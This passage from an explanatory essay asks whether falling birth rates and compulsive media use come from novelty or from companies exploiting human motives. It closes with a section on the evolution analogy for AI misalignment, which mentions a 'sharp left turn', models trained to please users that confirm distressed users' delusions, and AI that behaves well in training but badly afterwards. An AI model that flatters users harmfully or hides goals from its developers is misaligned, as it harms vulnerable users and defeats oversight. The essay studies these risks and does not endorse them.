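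An effect of 5 per cent is small compared with Brazil's fertility decline, and it does not fit exploitation well. Globo kept the soap operas that people watched, and childless heroines were convenient for plots about love, money and revenge. Its advertising income did not depend on how many children viewers had. The small families on screen were a by-product of selecting for popular shows, as soft flour was a by-product of breeding wheat for high yield.

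Some producers did intend to influence births. In 1977 the Mexican television executive Miguel Sabido made *Acompáñame*, a soap opera designed to promote family planning. He chose its story for its effect on viewers, but the aim was to help couples have the number of children they wanted, so he probably did not gain at viewers' expense.

### Competition over education

South Korean parents spent about 29 trillion won ($20 billion) on private lessons in 2024, and four-fifths of schoolchildren took part. In *Status Externalities in Education and Low Birth Rates in Korea*, Kim, Tertilt and Yum (2024) argue that this spending lowers fertility because parents care how their child ranks against other children. When one family pays for an extra evening class, other families have to do the same for their children to keep their rank. This makes each child more expensive, so couples have fewer.

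"Status Externalities in Education and Low Birth Rates in Korea" fits a model of households with different incomes to Korean data. Without parents' concern for their children's rank, fertility in the model is 28 per cent higher, and childlessness among the poorest fifth falls from 5 per cent to under 1 per cent. This increase would raise the 2023 rate of 0.72 to about 0.92, still less than half of replacement. The result depends on the model's assumptions about what parents want, and it is untested because no country has removed the competition. In the model, a 22 per cent tax on private education combined with moderate payments to parents raises fertility by about 11 per cent.

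The competition may help explain why payments to parents have achieved so little. Myers and Hooper report that South Korea has spent roughly $270 billion since 2006 to encourage births. They also cite a review by the demographer Lyman Stone that found benefits worth 10 per cent of household income raised birth rates by only 0.5 to 4.1 per cent. If parents use the extra money to compete, raising each child costs more as the subsidy grows.

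Tutoring firms gain from this contest, but the model does not depend on them, because parents who taught their children at home for five hours a night would put the same pressure on other parents. Firms probably intensify the contest, but nobody has measured by how much. Parents' desire for a high-ranking child is old, but an examination system that ranks a whole country's children together is new.

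### Broadband and smartphones

Most rich countries' birth rates fell again after about 2007, when smartphones began to spread. Older studies of home internet found effects in both directions. *Offline effects of online connecting* (Guldi and Herbst, 2017) attributed at least 7 per cent of the fall in American teenage births between 1999 and 2007 to broadband. *Does broadband Internet affect fertility?* (Billari, Giuntella and Stella, 2019) found that broadband in Germany raised fertility among highly educated women, apparently because they could work from home.

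The economists Hudson and Moscoso Boedo used differences in terrain to estimate how internet access affects teenage births. Rugged land makes cables and masts expensive, so it delays internet access for reasons that may have nothing to do with births. In American counties, ten more percentage points of long-run digital infrastructure led to a 9.8-point larger fall in the teenage birth rate between 2003 and 2018. But rugged counties also differ in industry, religion and drug deaths, and researchers can control only for the differences they measure. In *The Collapse of Teen Fertility in the Digital Era* (2026), they report a similar effect of mobile coverage on teenage conceptions in England and Wales. According to AFP's *Killing The Mood* (2026), teenage births in the United States had been falling since the early 1990s, so phones could at most have accelerated that decline.

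*Wide and Shallow* also contains a model in which people divide their time between easy digital contact and the slower work of building the close relationships that lead to partnership and children. In the model, American fertility would have fallen by 43 per cent less if phones had stayed as expensive as they were in 2007. The two economists chose the model's settings to match American trends in time use and births, so its good fit cannot show that phones caused those trends. Failure to form couples plays a large role in the model, but the paper's own review of the evidence notes that in Finland about 75 per cent of the fall in first births since 2010 came from couples who were already living together.

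Myers and Hooper used the fact that only AT&T customers could use an iPhone in the United States from June 2007 to February 2011. They compared 914 counties where AT&T's mobile broadband covered more than 90 per cent of people with 1,399 counties where it covered less than 10 per cent. Between 2007 and 2011, teenage births fell by 26.0 per cent in the first group and 13.8 per cent in the second. However, the covered counties were much more urban, so the raw gap of 12 points includes the effects of any other changes in towns.

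One of Myers and Hooper's methods gave more weight to uncovered counties that resembled the covered ones in race, politics and urban population. The other gave more weight to counties whose birth rates had followed a similar path before 2007. With these two methods, they estimated that the iPhone reduced teenage births by 4.5 and 8.0 per cent, and births at ages 20 to 24 by 3.2 and 6.6 per cent. Scaled to the country, these effects would explain 33 to 52 per cent of the decline in births per woman of childbearing age between 2007 and 2011. Myers and Hooper report that coverage by Verizon and Sprint, which did not sell the iPhone then, had no such effect on births to women under 25 in 2008 and 2009.

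The demographer Dowd, in *Did the iPhone Cause the Baby Bust?*, gives several reasons for doubt:

- The 2008 recession and housing crash hit urban areas especially hard, and these were also the areas with AT&T coverage. *My take on that iPhone fertility paper* (2026) adds that fertility fell by 18 per cent in large metropolitan counties between 2007 and 2017, compared with 12 per cent in rural ones.
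- The first method relied on so few comparable counties that its control group was worth only 77. When Myers and Hooper pretended that the iPhone had arrived in earlier years, it produced a false effect larger than the real first-year effect in five of the six age groups.
- Dowd reads the Sprint test as showing a significant false effect at ages 20 to 24, contrary to the paper's summary.
- Only about 12 per cent of women aged 20 to 24 owned an iPhone even in 2011.

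The estimates are hard to believe because so few people owned iPhones. Myers and Hooper calculate that if couples formed at random, 27 per cent would have included an iPhone owner. To reduce births by as much as the two methods imply for 2011, these couples would have to have had 14 to 37 per cent fewer births than others. This is only a rough check, because a phone can also affect people who don't own one, for example if their friends stop holding parties. But the effects were almost the same for married and unmarried women, which fits a recession better than a decline in dating.

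The paper's authors appear to have commented under Dowd's post, saying that new checks are reassuring and promising a revision. Until the revision is out, 33 to 52 per cent is better treated as a high estimate than a central one.

Even if the estimate is right, its dates count against exploitation as the main explanation. Dowd points out that the first iPhone launched without the App Store, which opened in July 2008, and that Instagram didn't launch until October 2010. Most of the effect would therefore have come from a portable internet connection, before companies had tuned many phone apps to hold attention, which is closer to novelty than to exploitation. Engineered feeds could have added to the decline after 2011, but the AT&T comparison cannot measure this.

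Mobile internet can also reduce births by helping women do what they want. In *Bridging the Digital Divide*, Gao, Mullally and colleagues (2025) linked Nigerian health surveys to the spread of 3G coverage. A typical increase in coverage cut the yearly chance of a birth at ages 12 to 20 by 1.3 to 1.8 percentage points. An earlier version by Gao (2025) traced the effect to later marriage, later first births and more use of modern contraception. Few people would say that mobile internet harmed a 15-year-old who avoided a birth this way.

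### Who gains when people have fewer children

A company exploits the motives behind childbearing only if it gains from people having fewer children than they want. Most companies that sell to adults do not gain from this. A streaming service earns the same subscription fee from a couple with three children as from a couple with none, and it might also sell the larger family a children's channel. It competes for users' time in the evening, and would lose nothing if they had more children and watched just as much.

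Some industries lose directly when births fall, including makers of nappies, toys and family cars. In the long run, every company needs workers and customers. Employers may gain for a while from staff who postpone children, and fertility clinics gain when people postpone too long. Neither has had to look for ways to make people want fewer children.

Governments have sometimes wanted fewer births for their own reasons. China limited most urban couples to one child until 2016 and enforced the limit with fines and, in many cases, forced abortions. This coercion worked against people's motives and did not depend on triggering them.

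Dating apps come closest to profiting from people's failure to form couples, because a subscriber who finds a lasting partner stops paying. In 2024, users sued Match Group, the owner of Tinder and Hinge, alleging that it designed its apps to keep them swiping. Hudson and Moscoso Boedo cite a 2026 study of Tinder's spread through American colleges, which found that it led to much more casual sex but had no effect on long-term partnerships. This is consistent with Tinder failing to help couples form, but it is not evidence that Tinder prevents them from forming.

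### Groups that still have large families

Some groups in rich countries have kept high birth rates. Ultra-Orthodox Jewish women in Israel have more than six children on average, while secular Jewish women there have about two. Amish women, who belong to a Protestant group in North America, also have around six, and the Amish population doubles about every twenty years. If 85 per cent of Amish children stay in the church, a couple with six children is replaced by about five Amish adults.

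The Amish and ultra-Orthodox Jews show that money, modern medicine and access to contraceptives are not enough to produce small families. Their example doesn't show whether novelty or exploitation lowers fertility elsewhere, because they keep out both. The Amish restrict phones, do without television and end school at about 14, and many ultra-Orthodox families use phones with filtered or no internet access. Both groups also avoid much of the competition over education, because their members gain status more from piety and family than from exam results. Religion alone doesn't guarantee large families. The Hutterites, a religious group living on communal farms in North America, had about ten children per woman in the mid-twentieth century, but their fertility then fell by roughly half.

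Secular Israelis are a more useful comparison, because they have smartphones, advertising and demanding jobs, yet average about two children per woman. Exploitation may affect fertility, but it does not by itself force a population down to 1.4.

### How much of the decline is exploitation?

Most of the fall in fertility comes from novelty, including changes in work, schooling and child survival that led people to want fewer children. Contraceptives, a product of self-directed search, then helped them have fewer. In the United States, the fertility rate has fallen by about 5.4 children per woman since 1800, and only 0.5 of that fall came after 2007. If phones caused 43 per cent of the fall since 2007, they account for about 0.2 children per woman, or 4 per cent of the total fall.

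Exploitation could explain more of the recent decline, which happened while companies were learning to hold people's attention on phones. It probably accounts for between none and about 40 per cent of the fall in American fertility since 2007. If half of the estimated phone effect is real, and half of that comes from products engineered to hold attention rather than from the device itself, the share is about a tenth. Both halves are guesses. The share could be larger in South Korea if tutoring firms cause much of the pressure on parents.

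The best case against this judgement extends Yudkowsky's point that businesses keep improving the alternatives to having children. Their combined efforts can produce childlessness even if nobody profits from it. Businesses also competed for customers during the age of abundance, so some of what looks like novelty may be the accumulated effect of that competition, and there is no historical record of a modern economy without it. On this view, even the wish for a small family is partly a response to products that companies selected for their appeal.

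This argument has some force for the decades since television, but almost none for the French villagers who were limiting their families in 1800. It also requires counting every attractive alternative to a third child as exploitation, including a career that a woman values. A better test would randomly assign friendship groups of young adults to phones with or without engineered feeds and count how many people form couples over several years. Nobody has done this, so the estimate for the period since 2007 could still change a great deal.

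## Compulsive media use

Studies of birth rates could not separate the effect of engineered feeds from the effect of having a phone. Media use is easier to study because a company can change one feature for a random sample of its users and measure how long they use the product. Some companies have let outside researchers run such experiments.

The motives at work include interest in what other people are doing, concern for one's standing among them, and attention to anything new. These motives fail, by the users' own standard, when people spend more time on a screen than they want to. There are three likely causes:

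- Screens are cheap and the material on them never runs out.
- Other people are on the same network, so anyone who stays away misses them.
- Companies tune the ranking of posts and the design of their apps on how users behave.

Cheap screens are a form of novelty, while companies may be exploiting users when they tune media to hold attention. Other people's presence on a platform is harder to classify because it can trap users without any company's help, though a company can make the trap worse.

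### Television before ranked feeds

Television supplied almost endless material for decades before software ranked anything for individual viewers. Nielsen, a company that measures American audiences, estimated that the average home with a television had it on for about four and a half hours a day in 1950 and about seven and a half in 2000. Individuals watched less, since several people share a set and some leave it on in an empty room. In time diaries collected by the sociologist John Robinson and his colleagues, American adults recorded watching about 10 hours a week in 1965 and about 16 in the 1990s.

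The later figure is a little over two hours a day. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar figure for social media today, more than two hours a day for a typical user. In Gallup polls in the 1990s, two in five American adults and seven in ten teenagers also said they watched too much television, according to Robert Kubey and Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi, who studied television habits.

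Personalised ranking cannot have caused the first wave of unwanted screen time, which came before it, but other kinds of selection may have, because broadcasters kept the programmes that held large audiences. Places where broadcasters competed less for viewers give a better idea of the effect of novelty alone. In the early 1970s, the psychologist Tannis MacBeth Williams compared small towns in British Columbia. One received only the Canadian public broadcaster, and another also received three American commercial networks. Children in the one-channel town watched more than half as many hours of television as children in the four-channel town. However, the public channel also carried advertising and some American programmes, so its programming was still weakly optimised to hold viewers.

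### Other people on the network

Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, tested how far people use social media because others do. In 2023 they surveyed more than 1,000 American college students about TikTok and Instagram. They first asked users the smallest payment they would accept to deactivate their account for four weeks. The researchers would later draw an offer at random, and a student could take it only if it at least matched the price they had named. Students therefore could not gain by naming a false price, and might miss a good offer or end up with a bad one.

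The researchers then asked students to name the same price again, assuming every other participant on campus had also been asked to deactivate for money. Lastly, they asked how much students would pay, or would need to be paid, to have all participants deactivate, themselves included. They told students this would happen only if two-thirds of the university signed up.

| Average among current users | TikTok | Instagram |
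|---|---|---|
| **Payment needed to leave alone** | $55 | $47 |
| **Payment needed if others are also paid to leave** | $39 | $37 |
| **Would pay for everyone to leave together** | $24 | $6 |
| **Share who would pay for everyone to leave** | 60% | 46% |

Economists usually measure what a product is worth to someone by comparing using it with not using it while everyone else carries on. Let *u*(1, *X*) be the value of using a free platform when a share *X* of other people use it, and *u*(0, *X*) the value of staying off it. The usual measure is

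*u*(1, *X*) − *u*(0, *X*)

Bursztyn and colleagues compare using the platform with a world in which nobody has it. They set the value of that world at zero, so their measure is *u*(1, *X*), which is −$24 for TikTok users. The usual measure, which compares using the platform with being the only person without it, is $55. So *u*(0, *X*) = −24 − 55 = −$79, which means that users would, on average, find four weeks as the only person without TikTok $79 worse than four weeks on a campus where nobody has it. The same calculation for Instagram gives −$53. The average TikTok user is therefore choosing a loss of $24 over a loss of $79.

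The researchers asked users why they stayed on a platform they wanted everyone to leave, and the most common answer was fear of missing out. In the 2026 brief, 40 per cent of such TikTok users and 76 per cent of such Instagram users gave it as their main reason. Only 5 per cent of respondents said they would prefer a world without map apps, which served as a comparison, so general dislike of technology companies is unlikely to explain the result.

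The exact figures are less certain. Only 57 per cent of the students who began the TikTok survey, and 46 per cent of those who began the Instagram one, agreed to take part in the deactivation study. Participants thought the joint Instagram deactivation had about a 45 per cent chance of happening, although those who thought it more likely were keener on it. The TikTok answers also conflict. Sixty per cent of its users would pay for a joint four-week break, but only 33 per cent said they would rather live in a world without TikTok. Perhaps some wanted a break from the app but did not want it to disappear.

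This kind of trap can arise without an exploiter. Bursztyn and colleagues point out that even fully rational people with perfect self-control can fall into it, much as Korean parents can push one another into paying for lessons. However, companies gain from making it more unpleasant to stay away. The paper's example is the iPhone, which displays messages from Android phones in green bubbles and so marks out their owners. The experiment did not vary any feature of TikTok or Instagram, so we cannot tell from it how much of the $79 comes from design and how much from students' friends being there.

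### Turning off the ranking

During the 2020 US election campaign, Guess and colleagues worked with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, to give a random sample of consenting users a feed that listed posts from newest to oldest instead of the ranked one (*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, 2023). Over three months, Facebook users with the chronological feed spent roughly a fifth less time on the platform than those who kept the ranked feed, and Instagram users spent roughly a tenth less.

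Some of that time went to other apps. Facebook users spent more time on Instagram, and Instagram users spent more on TikTok and YouTube. All of these apps also had ranked feeds, so the trial partly moved people from one optimiser to another, as the Norwegian slot machine ban did with some gamblers. If every app had dropped its ranking at once, total screen time might have fallen further.

Users of the chronological feed also saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, though on Facebook they saw fewer posts with insults or slurs. Ranking can hide material that people don't want. Some users may have left the chronological feed sooner because it was worse, so exploitation may not explain the whole difference in time spent.

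X, formerly Twitter, showed posts in chronological order until 2016, when it already had about 300 million monthly users. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested what ranking does, without the company's cooperation. In the summer of 2023, when users could choose between a ranked and a chronological feed, they paid American users to stay on a randomly assigned one for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the study.

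About a quarter of the participants had been using the chronological feed. Among them, switching to the ranked feed raised engagement, a combined measure of how people used X, by 0.14 standard deviations. Among the rest, switching from the ranked feed to the chronological one lowered engagement by only 0.06, which could be due to chance. Gauthier and colleagues also found that the ranked feed led users to follow new accounts, which they kept following after the ranking stopped.

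Switching ranking on gives evidence about why use rose, while switching it off shows what a ban would achieve in its first weeks, after the ranked feed has already shaped whom people follow. The difference between 0.14 and 0.06 is uncertain because the margins of error overlap. People who had chosen the chronological feed may also react differently from everyone else.

### Autoplay and recommendations on Netflix

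*An Experimental Study Of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay* (2024) tested one Netflix feature, autoplay, which starts the next episode five seconds after the last one ends unless the viewer intervenes. The researchers recruited 76 regular American viewers and randomly told half of them to turn it off. After 10 to 17 days, participants requested their viewing records from Netflix and gave them to the researchers, so the study did not have to rely on participants' memories.

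Turning autoplay off reduced viewing by 21 minutes a day and shortened each session by 17.6 minutes. The pause between episodes grew by about 24 seconds, but the time between sessions did not clearly change. Autoplay therefore seems to lengthen sessions without making them more frequent. One participant said that having to press a button made him notice he was on his third episode.

The 21 minutes need careful interpretation, even though they look large next to the participants' usual 50 minutes a day. Both groups watched more during the study than in the six months before it, probably because taking part made them think about Netflix. The group without autoplay increased its viewing less. The records also count episodes that play after a viewer has fallen asleep, and several participants said they used Netflix to fall asleep.

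It is also unclear how much of the extra viewing was unwelcome. Before the study, 95 per cent of participants felt in control of how long they watched, although 62 per cent were reluctant to have content continue automatically. Afterwards, about half of those who had turned autoplay off planned to turn it back on, mostly for convenience, and about a third planned to leave it off. Autoplay may be a welcome service for the first group, but it is closer to exploitation for the second.

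How Netflix ranks its recommendations seems to affect viewing less than autoplay does. In *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption*, Aridor, Chou and colleagues (2026), all Netflix employees at the time, analysed an experiment on about 8.6 million subscribers between February and April 2025. For 60 days, one group kept the recommendation system unchanged, while the other received every improvement the company released. The improvements raised viewing hours by 0.37 per cent and the number of days on which people watched by 0.21 per cent.

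These effects come from two months of work. If similar work raised viewing days by 0.21 per cent every two months, they would rise by about 13 per cent in ten years. But Aridor and colleagues cite a model by Zielnicki and colleagues in which going back to the main method of ten years ago would reduce viewing days by only 4 per cent. Either the gains don't last, or most periods bring smaller ones than early 2025 did.

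Aridor and colleagues also report that about 80 per cent of Netflix viewing comes from recommendations. Viewing would not necessarily fall by 80 per cent without them, because people could search for a programme or settle for a more popular one.

Netflix's improved recommendations did not clearly go against viewers' interests. Subscribers who received them finished 1.3 per cent more titles and gave 0.57 per cent more positive ratings, though the average title they watched was about as good as before. Netflix earns most of its money from subscriptions, and it designs its system to increase engagement partly because engaged people keep subscribing. A company that sells advertisements by the minute gains more directly from each extra hour of use.

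Researchers know much less about other features. According to the autoplay study, the effect of infinite scroll, which loads new posts as fast as a user can read them, still needed to be measured. Removing infinite scroll, autoplay and ranking together would show more about the total effect of tuning than any of these trials can.

### Why 31 per cent is not the share due to exploitation

Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022), in *Digital Addiction*, paid some people to use social media less for a limited time and found that those people still used it less after the payments stopped, which suggests that use is partly habit. They also let people set limits on their own future screen time, without paying them to do so. This reduced use by about a sixth, which suggests that some people have trouble controlling their use, since someone with perfect self-control would have no reason to set limits.

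Participants did not fully foresee their self-control problems, which matters to the debate over whether buyers can protect themselves from tempting products. Allcott and colleagues fitted an economic model to these results and estimated that self-control problems cause 31 per cent of social media use, counting YouTube and web browsers as well as social networks.

The 31 per cent is how much social media use falls in the model when a weakness is removed from the user and the app stays the same. It therefore doesn't show how much use companies cause by exploiting people. To measure that, we would have to remove the tuning from the app and leave the user unchanged. People also overuse things that nobody has tuned, such as a game of patience with a pack of cards.

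Suppose someone spends 100 minutes a day on an app with a ranked feed but would choose in advance to spend 69. With a plain feed, they would spend 80 minutes a day but would choose in advance to spend 62.

| Minutes a day | Ranked feed | Plain feed |
|---|---|---|
| **Actual use** | 100 | 80 |
| **Use they would choose in advance** | 69 | 62 |
| **Unwanted use** | 31 | 18 |

With the ranked feed, self-control problems account for 31 minutes, which matches the share that Allcott and colleagues estimated. Ranking adds 20 minutes. The user is glad to spend 7 of them because the feed is better, but the other 13 are unwanted. In this example, exploitation causes 13 of the 31 unwanted minutes, or about 42 per cent, and the remaining 18 would occur with a plain feed too. Different invented numbers would give a different share, and no experiment has yet measured all four.

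The 31 per cent figure can also leave out people who are worse off because of social media. A student who opens Instagram only because all her friends are there may be doing exactly what she planned, so the model has no self-control problem to remove. Yet she would pay to have the whole campus leave. If a company had deliberately made it more unpleasant to be absent, that would be exploitation, but the 31 per cent would not include it.

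### The four scenarios for time spent

No country could show what obesity would look like with exploitation but without novelty, but for social media, time spent in that scenario is zero by definition, because ranking can't keep someone scrolling who has no screen or content. The chronological feed trial gives a rough estimate of time spent under novelty alone. The table sets time spent with the ranked feed to 100.

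| | No ranking | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| **No screens or networks** | 0 | 0 |
| **Screens and networks, Facebook** | About 80 | 100 |
| **Screens and networks, Instagram** | About 90 | 100 |

Removing ranking cuts time spent on Facebook by about 20 per cent, and removing screens cuts it by 100 per cent. These shares add up to 120 per cent because they overlap, as they did for obesity. With a Shapley split, novelty accounts for 90 per cent and ranking for 10 per cent. For Instagram, the split is 95 and 5 per cent.

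These figures are low estimates of the total effect of tuning because Facebook and Instagram kept their notifications, endless feeds and other tuned features during the trial. Users also kept the accounts they had followed and the habits they had formed under the ranked feed. The figures measure time, not harm. If most of the time that ranking adds is unwanted, as in the invented example, exploitation accounts for a larger share of unwanted time than of total time.

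TikTok could differ considerably because its main feed consists mostly of videos from people the user has never followed. Without ranking, users would see a random selection of strangers' videos instead of their friends' posts, and that would probably hold them for far less time. More of Bursztyn and colleagues' users would pay to have everyone leave TikTok than the other platform, while fewer blamed fear of missing out. That would fit a larger role for TikTok's feed, but users' other reasons included entertainment and addiction, and the survey didn't test the feed itself.

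### The Los Angeles verdict

In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google negligent, blaming the design of their platforms for harm to the plaintiff, a 20-year-old Californian known as Kaley. She had started using YouTube at 6 and Instagram at 11, and testified that she withdrew from friends and family and developed depression and a distorted view of her body. KIOS's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026) reports that the jury awarded her $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages.

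Her lawyers concentrated on infinite scroll, constant notifications, autoplay and beauty filters. They had a legal reason to do so, because Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 protects companies from liability for what their users post. Their focus on design therefore does not mean that design did more harm than the posts.

Duffy reports in *Meta and YouTube found liable in social media addiction trial* that the jury held Meta 70 per cent responsible and YouTube 30 per cent. These figures divide responsibility between the two companies and do not measure how much of the harm came from design rather than novelty, family life or anything else. The jury could have reached the same split if design had caused a tenth of Kaley's distress or nearly all of it. TikTok and Snap, which owns Snapchat, had settled before the trial.

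The jury also had to decide only whether the companies' negligence was a substantial factor in her harm, not what share of it design had caused. A harm can have several substantial factors. The punitive damages don't measure the size of the effect either. One juror told reporters that the jury wanted the companies "to feel it".

Meta argued that Kaley's difficult childhood caused her problems, and the defence pointed to medical records of emotional and physical abuse at home. Her therapist had never recorded social media as a factor. YouTube presented account records of short daily use, but her lawyer, Mark Lanier, replied that she often watched without logging in. YouTube also denied being a social media site. Both companies maintained that science has not shown that social media causes mental illness.

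The evidence about Kaley's childhood weakens the case that design was the only cause of her difficulties, but design could still have contributed, because a vulnerability and a feature can act together, as genes and abundant food do. Lanier similarly said that her difficulties raised the stakes for the companies to protect children. The records of short use are more damaging to her case if they are complete, since a feature can have little effect on someone who rarely encounters it. Nobody can observe Kaley's childhood without Instagram and YouTube, so her case lacks the comparison that a trial with thousands of users can provide.

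Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, asked the jury why people would keep using a product if they were not having a good experience. Bursztyn and colleagues give one answer in their study of students, many of whom used TikTok or Instagram but would have preferred that their whole campus stop. Allcott and colleagues give another, which is that people can fail to stop when they want to.

Internal documents gave stronger evidence about Meta's aims. According to one, to "win big with teens" the company must "bring them in as tweens", meaning children just under 13. According to others, Meta allowed beauty filters although employees and 18 experts had warned of possible harm. Like the tobacco industry's records on ammonia, these documents are evidence of the company's aims but don't measure the size of the effect.

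A jury in New Mexico had ordered Meta to pay $375 million the day before. That case was about whether Meta had misled the public about safety and failed to protect children from sexual predators, so it provides little evidence about compulsive use. KIOS reports that in a second phase, starting in May, a judge would consider whether Meta had created a public nuisance.

In Los Angeles, Judge Carolyn Kuhl refused in early June to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. Meta filed a notice of appeal on 7 July (ABC News, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026), and YouTube followed on 13 July (ABC News, *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction*, 2026). The companies were to set out their arguments later. At the trial, both repeatedly asked whether the evidence about design had strayed into content that Section 230 protects.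 If an appeal court finds that design and content cannot be separated, it could overturn the verdict without deciding whether infinite scroll or autoplay harmed Kaley.

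## The argument from human evolution to AI training

Some writers treat contraception and junk food as a warning about AI. Developers make a modern AI system by training a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. They change the weights a little at a time in the direction that improves the network's score on some measure, a method called gradient descent. A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection. Developers then reward it for answers that human or automatic judges rate highly. Nobody writes the system's goals by hand, so it is not obvious what it will pursue in situations its training did not cover.

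The evolution analogy is the argument that selection for fitness did not produce humans who aim at fitness, so training AI for a goal may not produce AI that aims at it. Yudkowsky, who blamed competition between companies for irresistible games and candy, has made this argument for years. He and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, use it in chapter 4 of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, they are responding to the natural assumption that developers who keep selecting for friendly responses will end up with a friendly AI.

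### Five premises and their examples

The argument has five premises:

1. Natural selection optimised our ancestors for one thing, fitness.
2. The resulting humans do not aim at fitness. They aim at things that used to go with it.
3. This difference mattered little in ancestral conditions and became large when people acquired new technology.
4. An observer could not have predicted which things people would come to want.
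5. AI training resembles natural selection in the respects that led to these results.

If all five are true, an AI trained to be helpful will probably pursue something else, its developers won't know what, and the difference will grow as the AI becomes more capable.

Contraception is mainly meant to support the second premise. Soares argued in a 2022 essay that our ape ancestors ate from hunger and had sex because it felt good, since they could not reason about fitness. Modern humans can, but they did not start eating and having sex for the sake of fitness, and they invented condoms. A mind can therefore understand the measure that shaped it without adopting that measure as a goal. Sweeteners likewise support the second premise. SuperSummary's study guide to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* reports that the book mentions people who deliberately consume sucralose, wanting the sweet taste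 without the calories that made a liking for it useful.

Soares illustrates the third premise with snack food. He told the podcast Clearer Thinking that a taste for sweet and fatty food led our ancestors to eat healthily, until people invented fast food, Oreos and Doritos. He expects the helpfulness of present AI systems to fail in a similar way. Yudkowsky adds that contraception and other inventions came in a burst too fast for natural selection to respond. Soares calls the equivalent moment in AI the "sharp left turn", when a system's abilities suddenly extend to many new tasks but its good behaviour does not.

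The ice cream example supports the fourth premise. According to SuperSummary's account of the book, bear fat with honey and salt has more calories than ice cream, yet people often prefer ice cream. Someone who knew only that selection had favoured a taste for sugar, fat and salt might have wrongly guessed that people would prefer the bear fat. In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, a review of the book, Hanson (2025) paraphrases the claim broadly, saying that you can predict little about what a mind will want in other circumstances from knowing that evolution or training produced it. He also includes peacocks' liking for giant tails, but that taste evolved in the birds' ordinary surroundings, so it may illustrate unpredictability but not failure under new conditions.

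The fifth premise is about AI, so no human example supports it. Human evolution does show that selecting for something doesn't always produce a mind that wants it. In *The Standard Analogy*, a fictional dialogue, a pessimist makes this point and an optimist immediately agrees. They keep arguing because the optimist thinks developers can work out which kinds of training produce which goals.

### Is a taste for ice cream a failure of training?

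AI researchers call it misgeneralisation when a trained system, under new conditions, pursues something other than what its developers meant to instil. The usual cause is distribution shift, a difference between the training conditions and the conditions of use. Yudkowsky and Soares treat the ancestral environment as the training conditions and the modern world as the conditions of use.

Pope (2023) rejects this comparison in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*. He argues that a person's training happens during their own lifetime, as the brain learns from rewards and from errors in its predictions. A forager and a city-dweller are therefore two training runs in different environments, not one trained system that behaved well in the first and badly in the second.

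On this view, liking ice cream is not a misgeneralisation. When someone eats it, the brain's reward circuits respond and make the person more likely to eat it again, as reinforcement learning predicts. In a written exchange with critics, Pope distinguished behaviour that training rewards directly from behaviour that arises in any other way, and put eating ice cream in the first group. An AI that acquired a bad habit this way would have to show it during training and be rewarded for it, so developers could notice. The scenarios that worry people most instead involve an AI that behaves well throughout training and badly afterwards.

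Pope also argues that evolution had much less control over learning than AI developers have. Natural selection adjusted the genes that set up the brain and its reward circuits, and each brain then learned by itself. Pope estimates that a brain that updates twice a second makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, while selection makes one. Selection could not correct a child who was learning the wrong thing. To repeat this arrangement, a developer would have to create a learner whose own rewards leave out human values, give it billions of times more optimisation than the process that set it up, and never intervene.

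In *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, Pope applies this to ice cream. Foragers had no ice cream, so evolution could not penalise a taste for it, whereas researchers can penalise an AI for what it does wrong. Yudkowsky thinks gradient descent is a blunter tool than natural selection, which would make the problem harder for developers.

One critic in the exchange instead suggested comparing evolutionary history to a language model's training and a human lifetime to a single conversation, in which the model adapts to new text without any change to its weights. On this comparison, a modern person would be like a model in use, as Yudkowsky and Soares suppose. The critic granted that the parallel was inexact, and the facts about evolution do not require either comparison.

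The same critic also accepted that when an agent does what it is rewarded for, this is not an "inner alignment" failure, in which a system learns a goal different from the one its rewards express. But the fault is then in the reward itself, which researchers call an "outer alignment" failure. The critic expects developers to reward the wrong things because they choose simple rewards over correct ones. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent*, a mostly optimistic reply to the book, gives the example of models that are trained partly to please their users and sometimes confirm a distressed user's delusions.

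This reply also concedes that if AI failures are like the human taste for ice cream, they should be common but often detectable. Developers can look during training for a reward that favours flattery, whereas a hidden goal might not show at all.

Contraception is harder to fit into Pope's account than ice cream is. A woman who takes the Pill for the first time has never been rewarded for taking it. She knows what it does and reasons from what she already wants to a new action. Her motives came from learning and inheritance, but the action belongs in Pope's second group, and it cuts the link between sex and birth at once. This is closer to what Yudkowsky and Soares fear from a capable AI than a taste for ice cream that grows with each serving.

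### Breeding instead of natural selection

If developers' control is the main difference, dog breeding may be a better comparison than natural selection, because breeders choose both the animals' surroundings and the traits to select for. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* notes that people bred wolves into animals with smaller adrenal glands and a strong hormonal response to human faces, and that many modern breeds hardly ever attack people unprompted. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, who also prefers this comparison, thinks that humans bred for friendliness would probably be friendly across the present range of human behaviour, and that careful breeding might fail only far beyond it.

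Gradient descent also offers finer control than breeding. A breeder has to wait for a useful variation to appear, while gradient descent adjusts every weight in response to each training example. The optimist in *The Standard Analogy* draws a similar contrast with evolution, which selected only for the spread of genes and didn't specify how an animal should behave. Developers can supply billions of examples of the behaviour they want, and each one rules out some unwanted solutions.

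Breeding can also go wrong. The pessimist in the dialogue cites experimenters who selected insects for small groups and got insects that ate larvae. Others selected the hens that laid the most eggs in a coop and got bullies that made their neighbours less productive. The optimist answers that a careful designer could have foreseen both results. Dogs that behave well now may also not do so if they gain great power. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* concedes that superintelligent dogs might replace humans with ideal owners who loved them more.

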